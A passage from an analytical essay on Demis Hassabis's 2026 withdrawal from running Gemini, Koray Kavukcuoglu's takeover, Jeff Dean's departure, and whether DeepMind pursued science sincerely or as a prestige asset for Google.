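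Albergotti (2026), in *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year*, gives a similar but more personal explanation. Two people familiar with Hassabis's thinking said that he had been handing Gemini and the consumer products over to Kavukcuoglu for at least a year. They said that nobody had pushed him out and that he struggled to find satisfaction in being a technology executive. Albergotti had interviewed him in June and found him uninterested in discussing the products, though some of them were doing very well.

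Nolan's account of the unravelling makes the same withdrawal look worse. One engineer said that reporting lines had been moving away from Hassabis for a while. Another said they had never seen him walk around the Gemini area of the office, whereas Sergey Brin was closely involved. Several believed that Google was moving power from London to its headquarters in California. Google replied that Hassabis was often in the London office and regularly visited California, and that DeepMind would keep its own leadership and research autonomy.

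These accounts can be reconciled, because Hassabis may have been glad to leave a job that Google was also glad to give to somebody else. If running Gemini bored him, he would have spent less time with its engineers, and they would have noticed. Albergotti's sources were better placed to know what Hassabis wanted, but they may also have wanted to protect him. The engineers knew about the missed deadlines and the mood in the office, but probably not what Pichai and Hassabis had said to each other.

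The new division of work matters more for the mission than who suggested it. Hassabis now has the scientific title and advises on the models, while Kavukcuoglu runs the laboratory. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* quotes a memo in which Kavukcuoglu said that the mission to build AI responsibly for humanity's benefit had not changed, and that his "primary focus" was the Gemini roadmap.

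On the same day, Jeff Dean, until then Google's chief scientist, left with three colleagues to found Discovery Loop, a company for speeding up research in machine learning, science and engineering. Google is one of the investors, so it was evidently happy for this work to go ahead, but Dean told The New York Times that outside a public company, they could make decisions that were not purely in the company's financial interests.

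Kavukcuoglu took over a laboratory that was behind its competitors. In August, Micah Hill-Smith of the testing firm Artificial Analysis told Nolan that Google's strongest released model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, trailed the best models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese laboratories. He thought Google could still do very well without the best models because it also has its own chips, cloud business and applications. Google said it had begun training Gemini 4 before Hassabis stepped down, so the new leadership could not take all the credit if that model did better. If Albergotti's sources are right, Kavukcuoglu had also been taking over Gemini for a year by then.

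### Sincere aim or useful asset?

Hassabis may have sincerely wanted DeepMind to serve science but been unable to make a product company put science first. If so, the record should show that he protected scientific work while he had the power to, clashed with Google when its business got in the way, and chose science when he could no longer have both. Alternatively, DeepMind may have valued science all along as a way to attract researchers and impress the public. In that case, the record should show that it favoured projects that brought prestige, and spent less on them once they had done so or once something else mattered more.

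Some facts fit the asset reading well. The founders asked potential recruits whether they wanted to "build brains", a more exciting prospect than working for an advertising company. Three people said that Hassabis told staff to look for problems big enough to win a Nobel Prize if solved, though Google says the prize was never an end in itself. The AlphaFold team won one in 2024, and by the summer of 2026 DeepMind had reassigned most of the AlphaFold paper's authors.

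But many scientists want to do the science as well as win a Nobel Prize. The embargo on papers also fits poorly with the asset reading. Zeki's researchers think it may have weakened one of DeepMind's main attractions for researchers, so a company that valued science mainly for recruitment had a reason not to impose it. Google could still have decided that keeping secrets from OpenAI was worth losing some recruits.

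The August move is the best evidence that Hassabis was sincere, because he gave up the most powerful job in Google's AI business and kept his scientific ones. The evidence would be much stronger if Gemini had been ahead of its competitors at the time. Still, if he had only ever used science for publicity, he would have had little reason to be bored by successful products.

The two readings may be true of different people. Hassabis seems to have wanted the science, while Google seems to have valued it but also expected a return. The company defends its research partly by saying it matters for commercial success. From 2014 until about 2022 this difference hardly mattered, because Google could afford pure research and had no urgent use for DeepMind's staff. The scientific aim shaped the work in those years, but few other aims competed with it. When ChatGPT threatened Google's search business,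 Gemini took priority, and Hassabis, who by then was in charge of all Google's AI, either could not prevent this or did not try. He may have agreed that Gemini was the quickest way to AGI, in which case he would have seen much of the product work as a step towards the science.
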